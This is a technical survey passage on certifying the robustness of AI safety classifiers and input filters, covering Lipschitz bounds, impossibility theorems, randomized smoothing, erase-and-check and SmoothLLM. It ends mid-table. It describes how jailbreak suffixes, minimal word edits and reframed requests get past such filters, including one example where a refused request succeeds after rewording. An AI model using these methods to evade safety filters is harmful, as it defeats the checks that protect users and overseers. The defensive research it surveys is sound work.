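Training may not find a robust classifier even when the classes are separated. The score that Yang and colleagues construct uses the distance to the nearest harmful example of any kind, including those nobody has seen. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for every task in a certain family, some classifier is right on all inputs under every allowed change, yet any learning algorithm, averaged over the family, gets less than 51% right under attack. A learner can easily reach 100% ordinary accuracy on these tasks without finding the robust classifier, because one feature reveals the label perfectly in all of them.

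Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in practice. Three robust training methods made image classifiers smooth, but the classifiers did much worse on new images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. The researchers conclude that the trade-off seen in experiments comes from current training methods. That is plausible for photographs, but no training method can remove the trade-off for minimal pairs that differ by one edit.

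### Errors from too much stability

Most work on robustness tries to prevent sensitivity errors, in which the verdict changes although the right answer doesn't. Invariance errors are the reverse, with the verdict staying the same when the right answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) treats the two as competing risks. A minimal pair shows why they compete. If a filter passes a question about a tomb with a certified radius of 2 word edits, it provably also passes the same question with "tomb" changed to "bomb".

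An attacker can look for such cases by starting from a text that the filter confidently passes and making the fewest edits that turn it into a harmful request. The usual measures of robustness can miss this problem. A test that perturbs a benign text at random and counts every unchanged verdict as a success would score the filter as correct for passing the bomb question. Someone has to relabel the edited text to catch the error.

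### The Defense Trilemma

A system can also rewrite a dangerous prompt instead of blocking it. Let h(x) measure how harmful the main model's answer to prompt x is, and call x safe if h(x) is below τ, the level at which harm becomes unacceptable. A rewriting rule D replaces each prompt x with D(x) before it reaches the model. Ideally, D would be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and turn every unsafe prompt into a safe one. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule can do all three if h is continuous and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

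The proof takes four steps.

1. Take a series of safe prompts that closes in on some limit z. D leaves each of them unchanged, and since D is continuous it must leave z unchanged too.
2. At least one such limit is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a piece cut off from the unsafe ones, and the space would not be connected.
3. The harm along the series stays below τ, so h(z) is at most τ. As z isn't safe, h(z) is also at least τ. It therefore equals τ.
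4. The model receives z exactly as the user wrote it and gives an answer at the threshold level of harm.

Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with h(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The rule must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves 0.5 unchanged. A rule that sends everything from 0.5 upward to 0 would make every answer safe, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the result is harmless in practice if an answer exactly at the threshold is benign.

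They also show that the band of prompts whose harm lies within ε below the threshold τ is at least ε / (2L) long in one dimension, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the harm function h. With ε at 0.1, the minimum is 0.05 when L is 1 and 0.1 when L is 0.5. The minimum grows as L shrinks because h needs more distance to rise by the same amount. A smaller L also raises the minimum width of the region around an unsafe prompt p, which is 2(h(p) − τ) / L.

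This is weaker evidence against slope limits than it may seem. The formula gives only the band's minimum size, and the actual band can be wide at any L. Every prompt in the band with harm below τ is safe by definition, so leaving it unchanged is not a failure. L is also the slope of the harm in the main model's answers, which a limit on a guard model's score doesn't change. The same geometry does apply to a guard model's logit, where a gentler slope relative to the spread of the texts leaves more of them near the threshold, and an operator could send those for review. Bhatt and colleagues recommend reducing L because this may shrink the region that stays unsafe after rewriting. They note that it also spreads vulnerabilities over wider areas, though these are easier to monitor.

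A further theorem shows that where harm rises from the boundary faster than the rewriting can lower it, a whole region stays unsafe. To test it, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on a grid of prompt styles, arranged by how indirect the request was and how much authority it claimed. They filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe, and simulated rewriting as moves across the grid. One smooth rule moved prompts almost perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which harm falls fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. This is a weak test, because a rule that barely moves toward safety will leave most cells unsafe anyway. A rule that could jump up to eight cells left none unsafe, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't continuous.

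Real text is also discrete. No series of ever closer texts connects "tomb" to "bomb", so the second step of the proof fails. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always extend a finite set of measurements to a continuous function on a connected space. The theorem then holds on that larger space, but the unavoidable prompt z may not correspond to any real text.

They also prove a version for finite sets. A rule that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every answer safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Changing the bomb question into the tomb question does this, and Bhatt and colleagues agree that the defence works by merging prompts in this way. The drawback is that no later stage can determine which question the user asked, so the system must log any attacks before the rewriting.

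Another finite result in the paper concerns any chain of single edits that turns a benign text into a harmful one. If a classifier labels both ends correctly, its verdict must flip at at least one edit along the way. Every useful classifier therefore has such flips, however gentle its slope.

The main theorem does not cover safety classifiers that block. The paper's introduction lists input classifiers among the defences that share the structure it studies, but its statement of scope excludes them. The project's web page, *Limitations & Counter-examples*, also excludes hard classifiers, systems that reject a prompt, and filters on the model's output. A filter that blocks everything above a threshold switches abruptly from accepting prompts to rejecting them, so the theorem does not rule out a perfect one.

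### One text, two senders

A perfect filter is impossible when a harmful and a benign user send the same text. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for strategies to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they wrote that a coworker might try this on them and asked what to watch for, it listed the tactics with examples. Someone who wants to upset a coworker could send that second prompt too.

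If a harmful user and a benign user send the same text, the distance between their inputs is zero under every measure, so no boundary can separate them, whatever its shape or steepness. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question and 20 of them mean harm. Blocking the question fails 980 benign users, and answering it helps 20 attackers. Blocking half the requests at random fails 490 benign users and helps 10 attackers on average.

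Careful answers can recover part of the loss in some situations, but answers that fully help honest askers may also help malicious ones. Mattsson and colleagues study this with a game theory model in which an attacker and a defender have exactly opposed interests and both can read the AI's advice. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can always work out his. In nearly all such games, he can find it from hers by solving a set of linear equations, which they assume he can do. The result applies to advice that is perfect for the defender in every game. In another of their examples, the AI knows facts that the players don't. Revealing only some of these facts raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while revealing all of them leaves it at 1/2.

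Giving the classifier more context, such as the earlier conversation, doesn't necessarily make harmful and benign inputs less alike, because an attacker may be able to imitate a benign user's history as well as their request. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) derives the minimum help that such attackers will get in the worst case if the system keeps giving useful answers. When attackers can imitate benign users in this way, a system can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once.

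The paper proposes a trusted credential as a remedy, because it adds information that is hard to copy and that predicts how the person will use the answer. Suppose 90% of the 980 honest askers hold one and 5% of the 20 attackers get one. Answering only holders serves 882 honest people and helps 1 attacker, a far better result than any filter could reach from the text alone. It also turns away 98 honest people, and because an attacker can still get a credential, requiring one doesn't necessarily bring the minimum to zero.

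Mattsson and colleagues point to AI companies that already limit their newest models to approved users. They also suggest follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker, such as what the coworker has said so far. An attacker can invent an answer, so how well these questions work depends on what the system can check and how much effort it takes to lie convincingly.

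## Experiments with limits on weights and gradients

To guarantee anything about a classifier, a developer needs an upper bound on L that is small compared with the margins. Ordinary training rarely produces such a bound, so researchers have tried to enforce one by restricting a network's weights or gradients. They have tested this on photographs, news articles, film reviews and general text prediction. None of these experiments used a safety classifier, so they can only suggest how a guard model or a probe would behave.

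### What each method limits

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches differences between inputs more in some directions than in others. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is the layer's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, which shrinks all the singular values in proportion. The rest of the step can enlarge them again, so weight decay usually makes large values less likely without capping them. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) describe an exception in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, using an optimiser called Muon, whose updates have a limited size. If an update adds at most η to the largest singular value and decay removes a fraction λη of it, the value can't grow past 1/λ, which is 10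 when λ is 0.1.

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the layer's Lipschitz constant becomes 1. According to Luo and colleagues, Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to train image generators. It also shrinks singular values that were already small, so Newhouse and colleagues designed a "soft cap" that mainly lowers the large ones. The table shows the effect of each method on a matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5.

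| Treatment | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| One step of 10% weight decay | 3.6, 0.9, 0.45 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
| An exact cap at 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Replacement by an orthogonal matrix | 1, 1, 1 |

An orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, so it suits networks whose layers all have L at most 1. ReLU, the most common function between the matrices, replaces negative numbers with 0. Its L is 1, but it erases any difference between two negative inputs. Luo and colleagues describe an alternative that sorts the numbers within small groups, which keeps L at 1 without flattening the slope. A network made only of such layers has L at most 1 by construction.

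A gradient penalty acts on the network's output instead of its weights. The gradient is the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input coordinate, and L is the greatest length the gradient reaches anywhere. One version that Luo and colleagues describe adds the average of (gradient length − 1)² to the training loss. The penalty is 4 for a gradient of length 3 and 0 for one of length 1, but it is 0.64 for one of length 0.2, so this version also discourages gentle slopes. Training evaluates the penalty only at sampled inputs, and the slope may be much steeper between them, so a low penalty doesn't give a certified radius. Words have no gradient, so for text a developer has to apply the penalty in the embedding space, where most points don't correspond to any real word.

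### Why multiplying the layer bounds overstates the slope

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound on the whole network because any difference that leaves one layer enters the next. But the bound assumes that every layer stretches differences most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers and has three layers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The next layer does the opposite, multiplying the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. The last layer multiplies the first number by 10 and ignores the second. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product bound on L is 1,000. A change of 1 in the first number becomes 10, then 1, then 10. A change of 1 in the second number becomes 0.1, then 1, and then has no effect. The true L is therefore 10. An input with a margin of 20 has a true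 radius of 2, but the product bound gives a certified radius of only 0.02. Adding a ReLU between the layers doesn't change these figures.

The gap tends to grow with depth. Luo and colleagues cite a calculation for wide networks that assumes the main directions of neighbouring layers are random and independent. Under that assumption, the product is too high by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 10 for three layers and 3 billion for twenty. Trained layers aren't independent, so these factors are only a rough illustration. More accurate methods exist, including one that finds the exact constant of a ReLU network for certain distance measures, but they need far more computation.

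A loose bound can still be useful during training, since lowering it may also lower the true slope. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) added spectral normalisation to an image classifier that was already being trained on attacked images. Its accuracy on attacked test images rose by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points under three training schemes. Farnia and colleagues attribute the gains to a smaller gap between training and test performance. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added dropout to robust training.

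Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered photographs. One had a product bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. The network with the lower bound was less confident on unaltered photographs, but its accuracy and confidence both fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. The networks used different optimisers as well as different limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

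### A bound in character edits

These image experiments measure distance between lists of numbers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the product method to character edits in a system called LipsLev. Their classifier is a small convolutional network. It slides a window of 5 or 10 characters along the text, computes the same features at each position, adds them up, and turns the totals into one score per class.

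LipsLev bounds the effect of one edit in three steps.

1. The classifier represents each character by a vector. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one vector, so its size is at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two of them.
2. Each character falls into several overlapping windows, and the convolution has one weight matrix for each position in the window. The edit's total effect on the features is at most its size times the sum of those matrices' norms.
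3. The score difference between two classes changes by at most this effect times the size of the difference between the two classes' output weights.

The middle step needs a distance between sequences of vectors that may differ in length. LipsLev adapts the Levenshtein distance so that inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm, and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old one and the new one. The product of the three factors is G, the most the margin can change per edit. If the factors are 2, 3 and 0.5, G is 3, and a text with a margin of 7 keeps its verdict under any two edits.

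The researchers keep G at 1 or below by dividing each layer's output by that layer's factor throughout training. They then measure verified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and provably would still label correctly after up to a given number of edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the best version was 74.80% accurate on unaltered text. Its verified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

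Much of the drop at one edit comes from the proof rather than the classifier. The researchers tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of a text, and found that 62.07% of the articles kept their correct label under all of them. LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of these robust articles, but it took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. An exhaustive check is too slow at two edits, but an attack program reduced accuracy to 46.47%, so the true accuracy under two edits lies between the certified 13.93% and 46.47%.

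Short texts were harder to certify. The best result at two edits was 1.83% on single sentences from film reviews and 75.33% on long articles from a fake-news collection, although the researchers tested only 50 of those articles. This is discouraging for chat filters because harmful requests can be as short as "How do I build a bomb?", which has 22 characters.

A separate experiment on the film reviews shows that the limit also reduced ordinary accuracy. The researchers compared enforcing the limit with only adding a penalty on G to the training loss. A classifier that gives every review the same label scores 55.7% on this task.

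| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Bound G | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.2% | 129.1 | 0.0% |
| Weak penalty | 86.2% | 37.7 | 0.0% |
| Medium penalty | 81.6% | 8.8 | 0.1% |
| Strong penalty | 57.5% | 0.1 | 34.1% |
| Limit enforced in every layer | 66.6% | 1.0 | 7.2% |

The medium penalty cut the bound nearly fifteenfold but certified almost nothing, so most margins must have remained small relative to the bound. The strong penalty produced the highest verified accuracy by making the classifier nearly constant. Enforcing the limit worked better than either penalty, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points, a loss few operators would accept in a safety filter.

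LipsLev doesn't cover guard models, mainly because they use a tokenizer and attention. The tokenizer groups characters into tokens before the model processes them, and a single typo can change how it splits a word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that nobody could yet compute a Lipschitz constant for that step.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Guard models are transformers, networks built around attention. For each token, attention multiplies that token's vector with every token's vector to get scores, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Changing one token therefore changes both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

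Self-attention has no global bound on how sharply its output can change with its input. In a simple example without learned weights, three tokens have the single numbers a, 0 and −a as their vectors. For the middle token every score is 0, so each token gets an attention weight of one third and the output is 0. If the middle token's number moves slightly away from 0, the output changes at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3. That rate is 1 when a is 1, 67 when a is 10, and 6,667 when a is 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for every input.

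Luo and colleagues list several bounds that hold within a limited region. These bounds grow with the size of the vectors and usually with the length of the text. Real embeddings come from a finite vocabulary, so they stay within such a region, but the resulting bound may still be too large to use.

Newhouse and colleagues capped the transformer's weights and made three other changes so that they could compute a bound and enforce it throughout training.

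- They divided the attention scores by a larger number, so that small changes shift the weights less.
- They removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's activations and can greatly magnify small differences when those activations are nearly equal.
- They replaced the usual shortcut around each block. A standard transformer adds a block's output to its input, which can double a difference even if the block has a constant of 1. Twelve such blocks could multiply it by 4,096. The new version takes a weighted average of the input and the output instead.

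They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limit on weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Baseline without a limit | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. A much smaller transformer with a bound below 2 had a lower prediction error on Shakespeare than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

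Predicting the next word requires choosing among thousands of tokens, while a safety classifier needs only one logit. A classifier might therefore lose less accuracy under a tight limit, but we can't infer how much less from next-token accuracy.

A bound of 10^264 is useless as a guarantee, because for a margin of 10 it certifies a radius of only about 10^−263. The model may be far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. That seems right, but small activations on ordinary text don't measure slope, and an attacker can send unusual text.

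In experiments, any two inputs give a lower bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant, L. For example, if two inputs 0.1 apart have scores that differ by 5, L is at least 50. A successful attack can therefore prove that a classifier is steep, but a failed attack can't prove that it is gentle. A very large upper bound on L is consistent with either.

Even the bound of 10 doesn't protect a text with one typo any better than a text that someone has completely rewritten. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two texts at the token position where the embeddings differ most, using the root-mean-square size of that difference. They cap each embedding at a size of 1, so replacing one token or every token moves the input by at most 2. In both cases, the bound allows the output to move by up to 20 on the same kind of scale.

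### Linear probes

A linear probe avoids this looseness because its Lipschitz constant L in activation space is exactly ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector. An L2 penalty, which penalises ‖w‖² as in weight decay, therefore limits the probe's slope in that space. Applying spectral normalisation to a finished probe only divides w by its length, which changes no verdict or certified radius if the developer rescales the constant term and the threshold to match.

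Neither method by itself guarantees anything about edits to a prompt's text. Suppose ‖w‖ is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a margin of 3, so its certified radius is 6 units of activation. A paraphrase that moves the activations by 10 units may lower the logit by as much as 5, which would let the prompt through, or may not change it at all if the movement is at right angles to w. To convert the radius into a number of edits, a developer would have to divide it by the most that one edit can move the activations, which depends on the underlying transformer.

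The L2 penalty also penalizes weights equally in all directions, but paraphrases probably move activations further in some directions than in others. If two probes both have ‖w‖ = 0.5, they have the same L but can have very different flip rates. When paraphrases move activations by 4 units along the first probe's w, its logit changes by 2. When paraphrases move activations by only 0.1 units along the second probe's w, its logit changes by 0.05. An L2 penalty lowers the flip rate only if it happens to turn w away from the directions in which paraphrases move activations, or leaves the margins larger relative to those movements.

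Testing this would take fairly little compute. A researcher could compute the activations once, train probes on them with different penalties, and set each probe's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. The researcher could then compare how often each probe's verdict flips on paraphrases and how many minimal pairs it separates. Both measurements are necessary because a stronger penalty could improve one and worsen the other.

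### Local slopes after safety fine-tuning

Researchers can also measure slopes without limiting them. In an early example, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. To control the data fully, they built an artificial language in which each prompt combines a task with something to perform it on. Some combinations count as unsafe, much as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. A model with about 3 million parameters learned to carry out the safe prompts and to answer the unsafe ones with a fixed "null" token.

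The researchers measured the local slope at each prompt as the length of the gradient of the model's highest logit. After safety fine-tuning, these slopes were lower on unsafe prompts and higher on safe ones. Their explanation is that all refusals look alike, so the output need not vary much from one unsafe prompt to the next.

They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and unlearning also train it away from answers it should not give, and both reduced the slope on unsafe prompts more than supervised fine-tuning did. The table shows how accurately the models carried out the instructions in three kinds of jailbreak prompt, so lower accuracy is safer.

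| Training method | Safe task added to an unsafe one | Safe and unsafe content mixed | Task in an unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Jain and colleagues argue that the lower slopes make attacks harder, and the first column is consistent with that. But this is a correlation across three training methods that also differ in other ways, and no one varied the slope independently. A flat response to unsafe prompts may be a by-product of learning to refuse them well. The slope is also for the model's most likely next token, not for a harm score, so the result doesn't apply directly to a safety classifier.

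The other two columns show that slopes measured near a prompt can be a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Both kinds of attack succeeded almost every time, even against the models with the lowest slopes on unsafe prompts. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks produced activations and slopes similar to those of safe prompts. The attacks had moved too far from the original prompts for the flatness around those prompts to matter.

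## Certificates for safety classifiers

Bounds computed from a language model's weights are usually far too loose to certify its verdicts. Two other methods can prove properties of a classifier without bounding the slope of every layer. One combines the classifier's verdicts on many altered copies of an input. The other proves a property of only the network's last step.

### Averaging over random noise

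Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before that verdict can change. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the most common verdict has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified radius is

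R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies harmful and 10% benign, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is based on the classifier that would lose votes fastest as the input moves. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its winning share falls from 0.9 to 0.75 after a move of 0.3, and to 0.5 after a move of 0.64. Any other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the same move. The vote shares alone can't prove a radius larger than 0.64, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its verdict beyond that distance.

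Averaging limits the slope because two nearby inputs have mostly the same noisy copies. Suppose the original classifier's output jumps from benign to harmful at a single point on a line. With σ at 0.5, an input 0.1 on the harmful side gets 58% of the votes for "harmful", and an input 0.1 on the benign side gets 42%, so the vote share changes gradually across the jump. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that makes this precise by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. In the example that limit is 2, and dividing the margin of 1.28 by it gives 0.64 again. The limit holds however steep the original classifier is and whatever its architecture, so it also applies to classifiers that use attention.

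Randomized smoothing does not enlarge the certified radius of a linear probe. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier gives back the same classifier with the same radius.

The main drawback is the computation needed to run a guard model many times, perhaps 100, on every message. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower bound. If 10 copies all get the same verdict, we can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.74, which gives a radius of 0.32 when σ is 0.5. With 100 unanimous copies the radius is 0.94, and with 1,000 it is 1.37.

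Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was 67% accurate on unaltered images and provably correct on 49% of images under any change within that radius. A radius of 3 required four times as much noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

These results are for images. Adding the same noise to a text's embeddings would give a radius in embedding space rather than in words, so methods for text alter the text itself.

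### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a certificate for safety filters called erase-and-check. It targets attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, such as a string of nonsense words at the end that makes a chatbot comply. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
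2. Erase tokens from the prompt, up to a limit of d, and run the filter on each shortened version.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. If the filter catches that request, erase-and-check must block the attacked prompt too. Unlike randomized smoothing, the procedure uses no randomness or majority vote, and one flagged version is enough to block the prompt.

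The number of versions depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table gives this number for a 40-token prompt with d = 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

When the added tokens are scattered through the prompt, the computation required grows roughly as the prompt's length raised to the power d, so the guarantee is practical only for a few added tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens this way.

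A developer can measure the certified rate without running any attacks, because it equals the filter's accuracy on the original harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, the certified rate was 92% using the chatbot Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, and 100% using DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. The harmful examples in DistilBERT's training data also came from AdvBench, so its 100% rate is weak evidence about how it would handle other kinds of harmful request.

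Kumar and colleagues certify only harmful prompts, since few users would try to make a benign request look harmful. For benign prompts, they measured accuracy instead. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure classified 97% of benign prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. It therefore blocked 2% or 3% of them, which is 20 to 30 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on public chatbot conversations, though the prompts were different.

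Some of these false alarms are unavoidable. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is a harmless question, but erasing its last word leaves "How do I build a bomb". If the filter correctly flags the shorter question, erase-and-check blocks the longer one, because it can't distinguish a word that belongs to the request from one an attacker added. Each extra version checked is another chance of such an error, so a larger d increases both protection and over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, which should reduce mistakes on harmless fragments but can't help when the fragment is harmful.

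Some versions need less compute but have no certificate. One of them checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts that had an automatically generated suffix.

### Voting on damaged prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a vote to protect a chat model. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The chat model answers every copy, and a judge, which may itself be a safety classifier, decides whether each answer is harmful. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that received the majority verdict.

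Changing some of the characters in a prompt works against nonsense suffixes because they are fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%, depending on the kind of change. A plain request is usually still understandable with a few typos, although Robey and colleagues report a small loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

The certificate formalizes this fragility by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. One can then calculate α, the probability that a randomly altered copy disables the attack, from the prompt length, the percentage of characters changed and k. The binomial distribution gives the probability that the attack fails on a majority of copies. With 11 copies, this probability is 92% if α is 0.7, but only 8% if α is 0.3. The second result is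 worse than the 30% chance with a single copy, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

The value of k depends on the attacker's text, and no setting of SmoothLLM fixes it. If k is larger than the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes, no copy disables the attack and α is 0. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification. They also found in experiments that SmoothLLM resisted attacks designed with the defence in mind, but this result is not part of the proof.

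The three certificates promise different things and depend on different facts about the attack.

| Method | What it guarantees | What must be true of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | The verdict stays the same | The input moves less than R in Euclidean distance |
| Erase-and-check | A request the filter catches stays blocked | The attacker only adds tokens, at most d of them, in the allowed places |
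| SmoothLLM | A calculable chance of a harmless answer | Changing k characters of an added suffix disables it |

A harmful request written as a fluent story breaks the assumptions of both text methods, because it contains no removable suffix and a few typos don't change what it asks for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested input defences on such prompts and found that, on average, the attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence.

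*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typos with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that keep the meaning. This version has no certificate. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful story keeps the harmful request, so there is no clear reason to expect the vote to be correct.

### Proving something about a region of activations

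The other way to construct a proof is to start at the classifier's last hidden layer. In many classifiers, the final step works like a linear probe on that layer's activations x, with a logit of w · x + b. A proof about this step alone doesn't require a bound on the transformer.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to three toxicity classifiers they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded the last hidden layer, and drew a box around the resulting points. Then they asked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box, including those that no known text produces.

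Checking a box takes one short calculation, which finds the lowest logit inside it. The logit is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is lowest when each coordinate is at the lower edge of the box if its weight is positive and at the upper edge if its weight is negative. Suppose x₁ lies between 1 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 2, and the logit is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. The worst corner is (1, 2), with a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. That probability is above a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flags the whole box. If x₂ could reach 5, the worst corner would have a logit of −2 and the proof would fail.

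A badly aligned box includes a lot of empty space. If the harmful texts lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and the logit is x₁ − x₂ + 1, they all have a logit of 1. An upright box around them includes the corner (0, 4), where the logit is −3. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotated each box to line up with the directions in which the points vary most. They rotated the weights the same way, so the calculation stayed exact.

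Rotation doesn't remove the problem in high dimensions. Suppose a box has 4,096 coordinates that each run from −1 to 1, and the classifier gives each one a weight of 1/64. The logit at the worst corner is 64 lower than at the centre. But if the coordinates vary independently, the logits of actual texts have a standard deviation of at most 1. All 4,096 coordinates must take their worst values at once to reach the worst corner, and it may be that no real text comes close.

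### What the failed boxes show

Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample in every configuration of boxes they tested, meaning a point inside the harmful region that the classifier would label benign. They tested three classifiers at two thresholds, using either a single box or several smaller boxes around clusters of points. They conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes.

The result is less surprising because the classifiers had already misclassified some of the texts used to build the boxes. The lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the lowest thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80 respectively. Any box that contains a misclassified text must fail, and the single box contains all 10,000 texts. Sorting the texts by score would have revealed the same failure without any geometry. The clustered boxes may be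 more informative, but the paper doesn't report which of them contain the misclassified texts.

Kezins and colleagues present the misclassified texts as evidence that the counterexamples are real rather than artefacts of oversized boxes. The texts do show that the classifiers miss some toxic content. Testing whether the geometric method reveals anything new would require building the boxes only from texts that the classifier gets right and then checking the worst corners. Even then, a failed corner might not correspond to any possible text, because nobody can turn a point in the hidden layer back into a prompt.

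A box can also fail because it describes harm poorly. The single box for GPT-2 took in many benign texts as well as toxic ones, and a perfect classifier would have to leave part of such a box unflagged. The box for Llama, by contrast, captured only 23% of the toxic texts not used to build it. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to Llama spreading harmful texts over a wide region. Part of the cause may simply be the number of directions. A new text from the same source as the 9,900 used to build the box has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range in any one direction. Across 4,096 independent directions, it would stay inside the box only 44% of the time.

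### Gaussian mixtures

Kezins and colleagues also modeled the toxic texts with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions, which gives little weight to regions that contain no texts. A linear step turns each component into a normal distribution of logits, so the share above the threshold is easy to calculate. If the logits have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a probability threshold of 0.5 gives a coverage of 91%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the coverage to 66%.

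The two thresholds were chosen using 100 toxic and 100 benign texts. The first gave the best balance of errors on these texts, and the second was the lowest score of any toxic text. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same.

| Classifier and threshold | Mixture coverage | Toxic texts caught, of 100 | Benign texts blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
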